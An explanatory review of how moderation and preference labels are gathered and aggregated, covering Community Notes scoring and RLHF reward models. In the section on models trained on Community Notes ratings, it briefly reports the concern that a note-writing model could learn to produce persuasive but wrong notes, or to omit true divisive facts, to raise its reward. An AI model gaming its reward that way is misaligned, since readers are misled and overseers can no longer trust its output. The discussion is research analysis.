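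Platforms publish little about how they train on moderators' decisions, and the available descriptions don't always match. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) write in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* that Google's Jigsaw unit trained Perspective, a widely used toxicity scorer, on moderation verdicts from Wikipedia. But Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wikibench*, describe Jigsaw's toxic comment datasets as the work of crowd workers. If the second description is right, the labels are paid raters' opinions, which no moderator had to act on or defend.

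Kumar and colleagues also tested an Instagram feature that warned people before they posted a comment similar to ones previously flagged for abuse. They posted 150 comments that raters had found very toxic and 50 harmless ones. The feature warned them about 27% of the toxic comments and none of the harmless ones. A model trained on user flags can learn only from abuse that somebody reported, although the researchers found no common theme in the toxic comments the feature missed.

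For 2025 and 2026, the best public evidence comes from Community Notes on X, because the company releases the ratings behind it.

### How raters' beliefs and experiences change the label

Platforms don't normally reveal who made a decision, so researchers have used experiments to test whether the decision depends on who makes it. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a dialect common among Black Americans), and five contained ordinary swearing. The raters then answered questions about their own attitudes.

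On the prejudiced posts, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower racism ratings. The correlation was −0.57, which means these beliefs account for about a third of the variation between raters. More conservative raters also gave lower racism ratings, with a correlation of −0.44. The rater's race mattered less. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness, and white raters gave them 3.59.

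The largest correlation is partly due to overlap between the scale and the posts. The scale counts denying racial inequality as a racist belief, and one of the posts complained about not getting government benefits for being white. Someone who agreed with that complaint would be unlikely to call it racist. The correlation was much weaker for posts in African American English. Raters with more racist beliefs found those posts slightly more racist, but the correlation of 0.09 explains less than 1% of the variation.

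A majority label on a prejudiced post doesn't show what the raters believed. In one study by Sap and colleagues, 59% of raters were liberal and 29% conservative, so liberals would usually have outvoted conservatives when the two groups disagreed. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, the researchers assigned each post to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters. A developer who hires whoever is available is unlikely to get that balance.

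Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. On prejudiced posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with racism ratings from people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings from people low in them. The difference just missed statistical significance, and they call this part of their work a pilot.

Kumar and colleagues surveyed a much larger group, 17,280 Americans, and collected five ratings for each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. All five raters gave the same rating on only 15% of the comments. The researchers deliberately chose many comments that were likely to divide people, so ordinary posts would produce more agreement.

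They then estimated how each trait changes the odds that someone rates a random comment as toxic, holding the other traits constant. The last column below converts those odds to a flagging rate, assuming the comparison person flags 20% of comments.

| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 | 32% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 29% |
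| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 27% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 25% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 | 22% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 20% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 16% |

Politics made almost no difference here but a large one in Sap and colleagues' study, where conservatives rated prejudiced posts as less offensive and swearing as more offensive. The two results are compatible because such differences can cancel out over a random mixture of comments. A developer who checks only whether two groups flag the same number of posts could therefore miss that they flag different ones.

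The majority label also hides a disagreement over what to do about toxic comments. When raters found a comment at least slightly toxic, they wanted to avoid seeing it themselves 37% of the time. In 70% of those cases, or about a quarter of the toxic ratings, they thought nobody should be able to post it. A platform that removed everything with a toxic label would remove far more than most of these raters wanted. It would also struggle to tell users which rule they had broken. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose identical categories, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time.

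Kumar and colleagues suggest letting each person set their own threshold for Perspective. The filter matched people's wishes 37% of the time with one threshold for everybody and 68% of the time with personal thresholds. The single threshold seems to have hidden nearly everything, which suggests that people wanted only about a third of the comments hidden. A filter that hid nothing would therefore have matched their wishes about two thirds of the time, about as often as with personal thresholds.

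Chatbot developers face the same problem when they label conversations as safe or unsafe. For the *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer. They kept the ratings of 104 American raters, each of whom had judged every conversation. An in-house trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label.

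The experts' label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, the expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe", and in the other 4% the reverse. The experts may have noticed dangers that other people missed. But they also write the company's rating guidelines, which included questions about whether the chatbot had promoted a brand or taken a political side. A member of the public could reasonably find an answer that did either harmless.

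With 104 raters, a majority label of "safe" could hide as many as 51 people who disagreed, and a third of the individual ratings were "unsafe". Aroyo and colleagues had removed 19 raters for poor work, some of them for giving every conversation the same label. Uniform answers usually mean that a rater wasn't paying attention, but they can be sincere, since 30% of the people in Kumar and colleagues' survey would never have removed any comment.

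Because the dataset keeps every answer, other researchers can study how the raters disagreed. *SimBench* (2025) uses a larger companion dataset, with raters from the United States and India, to test how well language models reproduce the spread of human opinion.

### Wikipedia's deletion discussions and Wikibench

Wikipedia's editors argue over their decisions in public. When someone proposes deleting an article, others spend about a week debating whether to keep it, delete it or merge it into another. An administrator or experienced editor then decides which side has the better arguments under Wikipedia's policies, rather than simply counting votes.

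If no consensus emerges, the article normally stays. A dataset of outcomes may therefore use the label "keep" for both an article that everybody defended and one that split the discussion evenly. Editors can also improve the article while they argue, so the surviving text may differ from what somebody wanted to delete. A developer can recover these details from the discussion, but couldn't recover them from a record of private moderation decisions.

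Editors make far more decisions by reverting, or undoing, one another's changes. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, trained a model called Revert-Risk on these reverts. It developed the model to replace ORES, an older system that learned from editors' explicit judgments about which edits were damaging.

Kuo and colleagues describe an editor who was removing vandalism from an article while the vandal kept putting it back. The label recorded which of the two was more persistent. Revert-Risk correctly predicted that other people would undo the helpful edit, but that prediction is wrong if the purpose is to find damage.

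To get better labels, Kuo and colleagues built Wikibench, a tool that let 12 editors label edits during their normal work. Each editor recorded a personal label and could mark it as low in confidence. The group also maintained one shared label for each edit, which was the first editor's answer until somebody changed it. The tool notified earlier labellers of any change so they could discuss it. Wikibench didn't use majority votes, because Wikipedia's rule is that "polling is not a substitute for discussion".

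The group labelled 757 edits. On the shared labels, ORES had an AUC of 0.84 and Revert-Risk had 0.79, although Revert-Risk had done better when its developers tested both models on reverts. Each model did better on the kind of label it had learned from, so which one looked more accurate depended on the choice of test labels.

The shared labels involve less discussion than the method suggests. Only 57% of the edits had labels from at least two people, so the "consensus" on the other 43% was one editor's opinion. There is some evidence that the labels were sound anyway. Kuo and colleagues took 33 edits on which Wikibench disagreed with older labels from editors working alone, and asked five other editors to discuss them from scratch. The new group mostly agreed with Wikibench. However, all 12 participants had experience checking other people's edits, so newcomers, whose edits often get reverted,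 had little say.

### How Community Notes finds agreement between opponents

Community Notes is designed to keep the larger side in a dispute from winning by numbers alone. Twitter, now X, launched it in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate them. A note with a high enough score appears under the post for everyone.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explain how the scoring works. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. For each rater u and note n, the algorithm predicts

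rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this particular rater is. The number fᵤ represents the rater's viewpoint and fₙ the note's slant, so their product is positive when the two match. The note's score is iₙ alone, which is how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoints explain.

Nobody tells the algorithm who is on the left or the right. It estimates all these numbers from the ratings, by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty:

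0.15 × (iᵤ² + iₙ² + μ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The algorithm penalizes large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large viewpoint values. It therefore attributes ratings to differences in viewpoint where it can, and a note gets a high score only if raters with different viewpoints liked it.

Suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning people rate two notes. To keep the arithmetic simple, we ignore the penalty and set μ to 0.5, every iᵤ to 0, and fᵤ to 1 for people on the left and −1 for people on the right.

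| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, total | Slant fₙ | Score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0 | 0.4 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 on the left and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. For note B, it gives 0.9 on both sides. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 to appear, so X would show note B but not note A. A majority vote would approve both, as would Twitter's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be "helpful".

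Another thousand left-leaning raters wouldn't help note A. The method keeps the larger side from winning by numbers alone, but it gives the smaller side something close to a veto. If note A corrected a false claim that was popular on the right, ten people could keep the correction from appearing.

Twitter tested the method by showing people misleading posts with or without a note. In a survey of 7,387 users, notes chosen by the algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with the post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The algorithm's notes also seemed more helpful to Republicans, by about 10 percentage points, and to Democrats, by about 3. However, Twitter had used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to overstate the winner's effect. In the next survey, of 15,935 users, the reduction was 26%. That is still a useful effect, but Wojcik and colleagues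 worked at Twitter, and the second survey didn't include the 84% rule for comparison.

### What Community Notes leaves unlabelled

A note with a score of −0.08 or lower gets the status "not helpful". Notes that score between −0.08 and 0.40, including note A, get the status "needs more ratings", however many ratings they already have. This status therefore mixes notes that few people have seen with notes that raters disagree about. A developer who trains only on notes with the status "helpful" or "not helpful" loses many of the most contentious ones.

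Most notes never get a verdict. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a language model's notes on X and found that 13% reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes. Only about 1% of the model's notes were rated "not helpful", leaving about 86% without a verdict. The model's notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, so the comparison may be unfair to the model.

Successful human notes took a median of 5.9 hours to qualify, and many people may have seen the post by then. Notes also appear slowly according to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In November 2025, X began testing a new way to score notes.

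After a first round of scoring, the original algorithm also dropped any rater whose ratings matched fewer than 66% of the provisional "helpful" and "not helpful" labels. Together with a similar rule for people who wrote poor notes, this removed about half of all raters. Polarised notes didn't count towards the 66%, so people could support their own side on those without being dropped. But somebody who often rejected notes that both sides liked would be dropped, even if they had spotted an error that everybody else had missed.

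Agreement between opponents doesn't guarantee that a note is correct. If people on both sides believe the same mistake, a note that repeats it can get a high score.

### Language models trained on Community Notes ratings

X publishes its notes, ratings and scoring code, so developers can use them to train models. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note and combine those predictions into an expected iₙ. The language model would then learn to write notes that raise this number. A note that appealed only to the larger group would earn little reward.

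Li and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, warn that a model could learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong, or settle on a bland style that offends nobody. A true but divisive fact might lower a note's score, in which case the model would learn to leave the fact out. They suggest also rewarding drafts that try something new, but they don't test the method.

X's own AI note writer now learns from the community's ratings, all of which still come from humans. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes models that direct volunteers' attention to the notes most likely to succeed. X also allows AI writers to submit more notes if their earlier ones did well. According to the paper, AI writers supported an 86% increase in the number of helpful notes shown.

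These models save volunteers' time, but they could also limit what later models learn. If a model wrongly predicts that a note will fail and few people rate it as a result, the mistake won't show up in the data. Allstate's recommendations could shape its later data similarly. Community Notes has a safeguard that Allstate's claimants lacked, since any volunteer can write a competing note.

In February 2026 X also introduced Collaborative Notes. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), X's chatbot Grok drafts a note and then revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and written suggestions. The wording becomes a compromise, so a model later trained on these notes would learn from text adjusted to suit the volunteers.

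Eight AI bots write half of the notes on X, according to an Indicator report linked from its *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, writes that X runs the six dominant bots. The volunteers who rate these notes can reject them, but X now has a large say in which notes they consider.

Meta has replaced its professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version of Community Notes. In *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) reviewed how it performed in the first nationwide American election since the change. As the title indicates, some of the notes were not fact checks. A developer who labeled every post with a note "false" would therefore mislabel some true posts.

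## How reward models combine conflicting preferences

A request for a wedding speech has no correct answer to train a chatbot on, so developers show raters two outputs and ask which is better. A reward model learns to predict those choices, and the chatbot then learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly. Like the score of a Community Note, this reward combines the views of people who disagree. Twitter chose its rule for combining them, but many developers of reward models use a voting rule without deliberately choosing it.

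### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a user asks how to request a pay rise. The chatbot writes two replies, and a rater picks the better one. After collecting many such choices, the developer trains a reward model to give each reply a score, r. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It turns a pair of scores into the chance that a rater picks one reply over the other:

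P(A chosen over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

The predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A's score is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, it is 95%. Training adjusts the scores to minimise log loss on the raters' choices.

The chatbot then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the chatbot's behavior from changing too much during training. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

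One score per reply is enough if raters have the same tastes and their choices differ only by chance. If their tastes differ, there may be no set of scores that fits all their choices.

### Why preference training amounts to a Borda count

The reward model normally sees the prompt and the replies but not who chose between them. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information hidden context and proves that, when it is missing, Bradley-Terry training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others across all voters' rankings.

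Suppose 60% of raters rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each reply to each of the others.

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

Most raters prefer A to each alternative, but the reward model scores B highest. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to the raters' choices puts B's score 0.31 above A's and C's score 1.24 below A's. The model therefore predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. Three scores can't reproduce all three pairwise results, and B's score is higher because every rater prefers B to C.

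If the raters never see C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher score. A developer can change the winner from A to B by adding C, which nobody ranks first, without changing anyone's opinion. Borda count violates one of Nash's conditions for a sensible bargain, that removing an option the parties wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the deal.

The result also depends on how common C is. If the developer draws both replies in each pair at random from the same pool, B wins when C makes up more than a fifth of the pool, and A wins when C makes up less.

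The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of replies is compared equally often, and that the model can give each reply any score. Developers have limited data, and a reply may appear in only one comparison, so the model has to generalise from similar replies. In a small simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores closely matched the Borda count. For a real chatbot, it's safer to assume that the scores tend to follow the Borda count than that they match it exactly.

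B may also be the better choice, because every rater puts it first or second, while 40% put A last. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that preference training ranks replies by their average value to raters if hidden differences between raters make the value of every reply vary around its average in the same way. The trained ranking can differ from the ranking by average value when some replies matter much more to a few people than to everyone else.

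### Who is recruited

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the company collects feedback from these customers, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, although a few students may need it to afford college. With more low-income raters, the labels would change even though the advice was the same.

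Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that there is a minimum mismatch between a single reward model and a group's preferences. This minimum is larger for groups with unusual preferences and smaller for groups that make up more of the raters. They also trained a small language model on the preferences of a simulated majority that wanted positive film reviews and a minority that wanted concise ones. The model wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness.

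Studying this with real people requires a record of who they are. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. For Britain and the United States, the researchers recruited samples that roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. For the rest of the world, they ran 33 national studies so that countries with many online workers wouldn't dominate. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

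Most preference datasets contain far less information about raters, so researchers have also tested finished reward models. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven openly available reward models on questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every answer option, and Elle converted the scores into percentages to compare with how people had answered. In a similar test with PRISM's participants, agreement ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across the models, where 1 is a perfect match.

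The choice of reward model affected this figure more than the choice of demographic group did, but the seven models tended to match the same groups best. On the American surveys, the average correlation between their rankings of the groups was 0.67, and the best match was with people from the South with less formal education.

The method may explain part of that result. A reward model that gives all the answers similar scores looks like an evenly divided public, so it will match whichever group is most evenly divided. The audit also can't show whether a match comes from the raters or from the text the underlying language model was trained on earlier. Describing a target group in the prompt didn't reliably move the scores towards that group's views.

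Developers also choose whose ratings to keep. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that some raters in PRISM and a second dataset answered inconsistently. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points out of 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these raters had no real opinion, as when someone gives wildly different ratings to routine greetings. Leaving out such ratings probably improves the data. However, removing the same number of raters at random would also reverse some close votes. Raters may also be inconsistent because the question is hard, and keeping only consistent raters would then give more weight to people who find it easy.

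### Whose instructions the raters follow

The clearest measurement of how instructions to raters affect reward models comes from preference data released by the AI company Anthropic. Raters chose the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and another on both, then tested all three on replies to jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

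| Instruction behind the training data | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed with raters on which reply was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more helpful reply | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Choose the less harmful reply | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both halves combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The two halves contain different conversations, so the instructions may not account for the whole difference. But no rater was asked to trade off helpfulness against harm, and the combined model's trade-off between them depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer happened to include.

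Raters may also read the same instruction differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. When this causes the disagreement, they recommend fixing the question before building anything to accommodate the disagreement. Checking each rater's consistency won't reveal the problem, because each rater may apply their own meaning every time.

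Raters can also disagree because the user's request is unclear. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied why raters disagreed in two large preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In about a fifth of the disputed pairs examined, each reply answered a different reasonable reading of the request. For example, when a user asked the model to pretend to be a database server, one reply described what a server does, and the other acted like one and waited for a command.

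Kirk and colleagues deliberately left "a good reply" undefined so that participants would apply their own standards. That removes the influence of whoever writes the guidelines, but it makes the choice of participants more important.

Outsiders can rarely tell how much a company's instructions have changed its chatbot. To find out, they would need to have similar groups of people judge the same replies under different instructions, and then train a reward model on each group's labels.

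### Which outputs are compared, and who compares them

Raters can choose only among the replies they see. In PRISM, the researchers told the language models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't influence the ratings and participants wouldn't get tired. The limit was reasonable, but it meant that participants who wanted a full explanation couldn't choose one. Length is also a common cause of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues found that it contributed to 38% of disputed pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2.

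The worked example shows how adding C can change the winner, but there is little evidence of how often this happens in practice. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) raises this possibility for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits Bradley-Terry scores to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others. The paper proves that an uneven choice of pairs can put a much less useful chatbot at the top, but it doesn't measure whether this has happened on Chatbot Arena.

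Better evidence exists on the related choice of who judges which output. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) tested how far this choice could move a model if every rater answered honestly. It used the chatbot safety ratings from 104 Americans whose majority often disagreed with in-house experts. Because each person had rated every conversation, the researchers could simulate a project in which each had time for only three.

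An algorithm used each rater's past ratings to assign them conversations they were likely to call unsafe. Every rater still did the same amount of work, and each conversation still had three raters with a fixed mix of genders. In one version of the test, the model trained on these ratings flagged 72% of new conversations as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past ratings. In another version, the figures were 5% and 0%.

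Liu and colleagues found a smaller but steadier effect with ratings of hazards in road videos. Assignments designed to raise the scores raised them by about 3.6 points out of 100, and those designed to lower the scores lowered them by about 3.5. Making some assignments by a rule that ignored past ratings reduced the gap between the two models.

People in these datasets rated single items instead of comparing pairs, so the size of the effect on a typical reward model is unknown. A developer could also produce a similar effect by accident. For example, if raters can skip tasks and people who are easily offended skip political conversations, the labels on those conversations will come from everyone else.

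### Who gains by misreporting

Borda count can reward raters for lying. In the worked example, A's supporters like C least, but if just over a third of them claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall below A's 1.2 and A would win.

In theory, one dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing training method almost completely, as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves. In the paper's example, this rater disagrees sharply with everyone else and gains influence by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the outputs that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

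A method that never rewards raters for lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. With 50 raters, that is 2%. The proof relies on a classic voting result. When there are at least three options, a rule that never rewards lying must either let one voter decide or restrict the choice to two options fixed in advance.

As a partial solution, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose estimating each rater's preferences separately and then taking the median. An extreme answer can't move a median far, and the incentive to lie shrinks as each rater judges more examples. But the method assumes the model can adjust every feature of its outputs independently. A chatbot may not be able to do that, since a more detailed reply is usually longer.

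Strategic lying by raters is still hypothetical, though *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. Most paid raters have little reason to care how a chatbot will answer strangers, and to bury B they would need to know how other raters were voting. They can protect their income more directly by guessing what the client wants. The motive to lie would be stronger among users who care about the outcome, such as political activists rating a chatbot's answers about an election, or Community Notes raters whose votes help train a note-writing model.

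### Confident scores for contested pairs

A reward model could at least show where raters disagreed by giving the two replies similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens using MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four raters each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. After they set aside cases where nobody felt strongly, raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. The standard public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement.

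Zhang and colleagues first trained reward models on majority labels. When raters disagreed about which of two responses was better, these models scored the responses about as far apart as when raters agreed. A chatbot trained with these models would therefore receive roughly as much reward for pleasing one side of a dispute as for pleasing everyone.

Keeping every rater's answer should in principle help, because a model trained on a 60–40 split can learn to predict 60%. But models trained on all the answers still failed to separate contested pairs from agreed ones. The researchers tested whether a small gap between a pair's two scores indicated that the pair was contested, using AUC, where guessing scores 0.5. Their Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Two much larger reward models, among the best available, scored 0.40 and 0.49.

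Part of the problem may be that the models weren't very good at predicting preferences in general, matching individual raters' choices only about 65% to 68% of the time. A more accurate model might detect more of the disputes, but a single score per reply still couldn't show whether raters found two replies equally good or disagreed strongly about which was better.

### How far training can fall short of average welfare

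Even a perfect forecast of raters' choices may not reveal which reply does the most good. Gölz and colleagues measure this problem with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average benefit / average benefit from the trained model

A distortion of 1 is ideal, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half the benefit they could have had.

In this analysis, each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each reply and chooses between replies according to their own Bradley-Terry formula. A number β sets how reliably people choose the reply that benefits them more. If β is 5, someone who gets the full benefit from one reply and none from the other picks the better one 99% of the time.

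The Pell Grant shows what can go wrong. Suppose a fifth of students get a benefit of 1 from a reply that mentions the grant and 0 from one that doesn't. The rest get 0.1 from the reply without it and 0 from the reply with it. With β at 5, the first group picks the grant reply 99% of the time and the second group picks it 38% of the time. Overall, it wins

0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.38 ≈ 50%

of comparisons. The replies look tied, but mentioning the grant gives an average benefit of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for leaving it out. The low-income students' choices can't show how much more they have at stake, because nobody can pick a reply more than 100% of the time.

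Gölz and colleagues used a case like this, with many possible replies, to prove a limit on all training methods. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Collecting more comparisons from new people doesn't lower this limit. Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. They proved that its distortion can exceed this limit but not the limit's square, which is about 6.4 here.

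That guarantee disappears once the developer limits how far the chatbot can move from its starting point, as developers normally do. Suppose most comparisons pit reply X or reply Y against a popular reply Z. Training mostly fits the comparisons with Z and may rank X and Y in the wrong order. If it does, and the original chatbot almost never writes Z and can't move far enough to start, the trained chatbot will favor the worse of X and Y. The distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

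Gölz and colleagues designed these cases to be as bad as possible, and they didn't measure how far any real chatbot falls short. The limit is also much less worrying if people's choices are noisier, at only about 1.08 when β is 1.

### Remedies and what they cost

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores, which should be wide when hidden context matters. A developer can then train the chatbot to avoid replies that might score very badly with some raters, instead of those that score badly on average.

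The experiment used Anthropic's mixed data, without telling the model which instruction raters had followed for each comparison. The best version scored the harmful reply higher for 13% of jailbreaks, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. It agreed with raters about helpfulness 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. All of the improvement on jailbreaks came from the cautious scoring, without which the same model did worse than the ordinary one.

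This kind of caution gives more weight to whoever dislikes a reply most. That is appropriate when a user asks for help with a crime, but it could also make a chatbot avoid mentioning the Pell Grant if wealthier students disliked reading about it.

Zhang and colleagues trained another version on the strength of each rater's preference. It raised the AUC for spotting contested pairs to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, without making the model less accurate at predicting choices. A different design reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2 but was slightly less accurate. Both designs improve detection, but the models would still miss many disputes. Someone also has to decide what the chatbot should do about the disputes the models find.

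Chakraborty and colleagues' method, MaxMin-RLHF, makes that decision by protecting the worst-off group. It sorts raters into groups by their choices, trains a reward model for each group, and then trains the chatbot to raise the lowest of the groups' scores. Suppose everyone in the worked example gets 2 points from their favourite reply, 1 from the next and 0 from the last. If the chatbot must always give the same reply, this method picks B, because A and C each give one group 0 points.

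The method would still pick B if the smaller group were 1% of raters instead of 40%. This protects minorities but also gives very small groups a lot of power, like the ten raters who could block a Community Note. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that raters can gain by lying under this method too.

The protection may also be weaker for the smallest groups, which need it most. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF produced worse replies for a minority as the minority's share of the raters shrank. This is probably because a reward model for a small group has few examples to learn from. The paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share part of what they learn.

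Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a single score. It trains the chatbot in a game where the goal is to write replies that raters would choose at least half the time against any competitor's. In the worked example, the chatbot always picks A because A beats both alternatives, so adding or removing C makes no difference.

Gölz and colleagues proved that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.5 when β is 5, regardless of how the developer chooses the pairs or how far the chatbot can move. But it doesn't account for how strongly raters feel. The 40% of raters who like A least get A every time, even if they care far more about the choice than the other 60% do.

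A chatbot that knows something about its users can give different users different replies. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the guarantee to every group the developer lists in advance, even when the groups overlap. The paper tests the method on one simulated comparison per person, based on people's ratings of four coffees.

The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. This means the group got about 93% of the benefit of the single choice that was best for it, up from 78%. The method helps only if group membership predicts what people want and the chatbot knows each user's groups. The test also involved choosing among four coffees, which is much simpler than writing a reply.

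### Moving the compromise into a written text

A developer can also write down what makes a reply good and have a language model compare replies by that standard. Anthropic introduced a version of this in 2022, calling the text a constitution, and published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, compared their views with the document, and changed some of the text.

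When labels follow a written text, much of the bargaining happens before anyone labels a reply. The company's lawyers, researchers and product staff may argue over a sentence about medical advice that then affects thousands of labels. Influence moves from the raters to the people who draft the text, and to members of the public if the company consults them and acts on what they say. Outsiders can read a published text and object to it, which they can't do with the private judgments of anonymous raters.

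The power test also becomes easier to apply, because a developer can have one model label the same replies under two different texts and count the labels that change.

People can agree on written principles and still disagree about what they mean for a particular reply. PRISM's participants rated the importance of several principles before they talked to any chatbot. Most agreed that replies should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. The average was only 54 for whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, and opinions varied widely. A public consultation may therefore produce a clear majority for principles that people already agreed on.

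Kirk and colleagues also found only weak correlations between the principles people said were important and the reasons they later gave for preferring a reply. The two parts of the study asked somewhat different questions, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a developer who consults people only about principles could build a chatbot whose replies those people don't like.

When written guidance doesn't settle a case, the model applying it has to decide. Zhang and colleagues tested how language models judge pairs of replies on which human raters disagree. In the MultiPref dataset, a model using a popular set of judging instructions picked a winner in 74% of these pairs, about the same rate as when raters agreed. When raters were split between a reply that did what the user asked and one that refused, the model chose the compliant reply 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.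 The model wasn't following a constitution, and a detailed one might have settled more of these cases.

AI feedback can replace the people in a negotiation. In *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a language model argued over 1,100 invented dilemmas, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. The copies had opposing personas, such as one who wants to cut costs and one who wants the best quality. A second model decided whether they had reached an agreement and scored the result from 0 to 5 against a rubric that rewarded solutions that increased people's knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

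The trained model became much better at reaching concrete solutions, and it followed the rubric about as well as a model trained without negotiation. However, other language models judged both, so the results don't show whether people with a stake in such disputes would accept the solutions.

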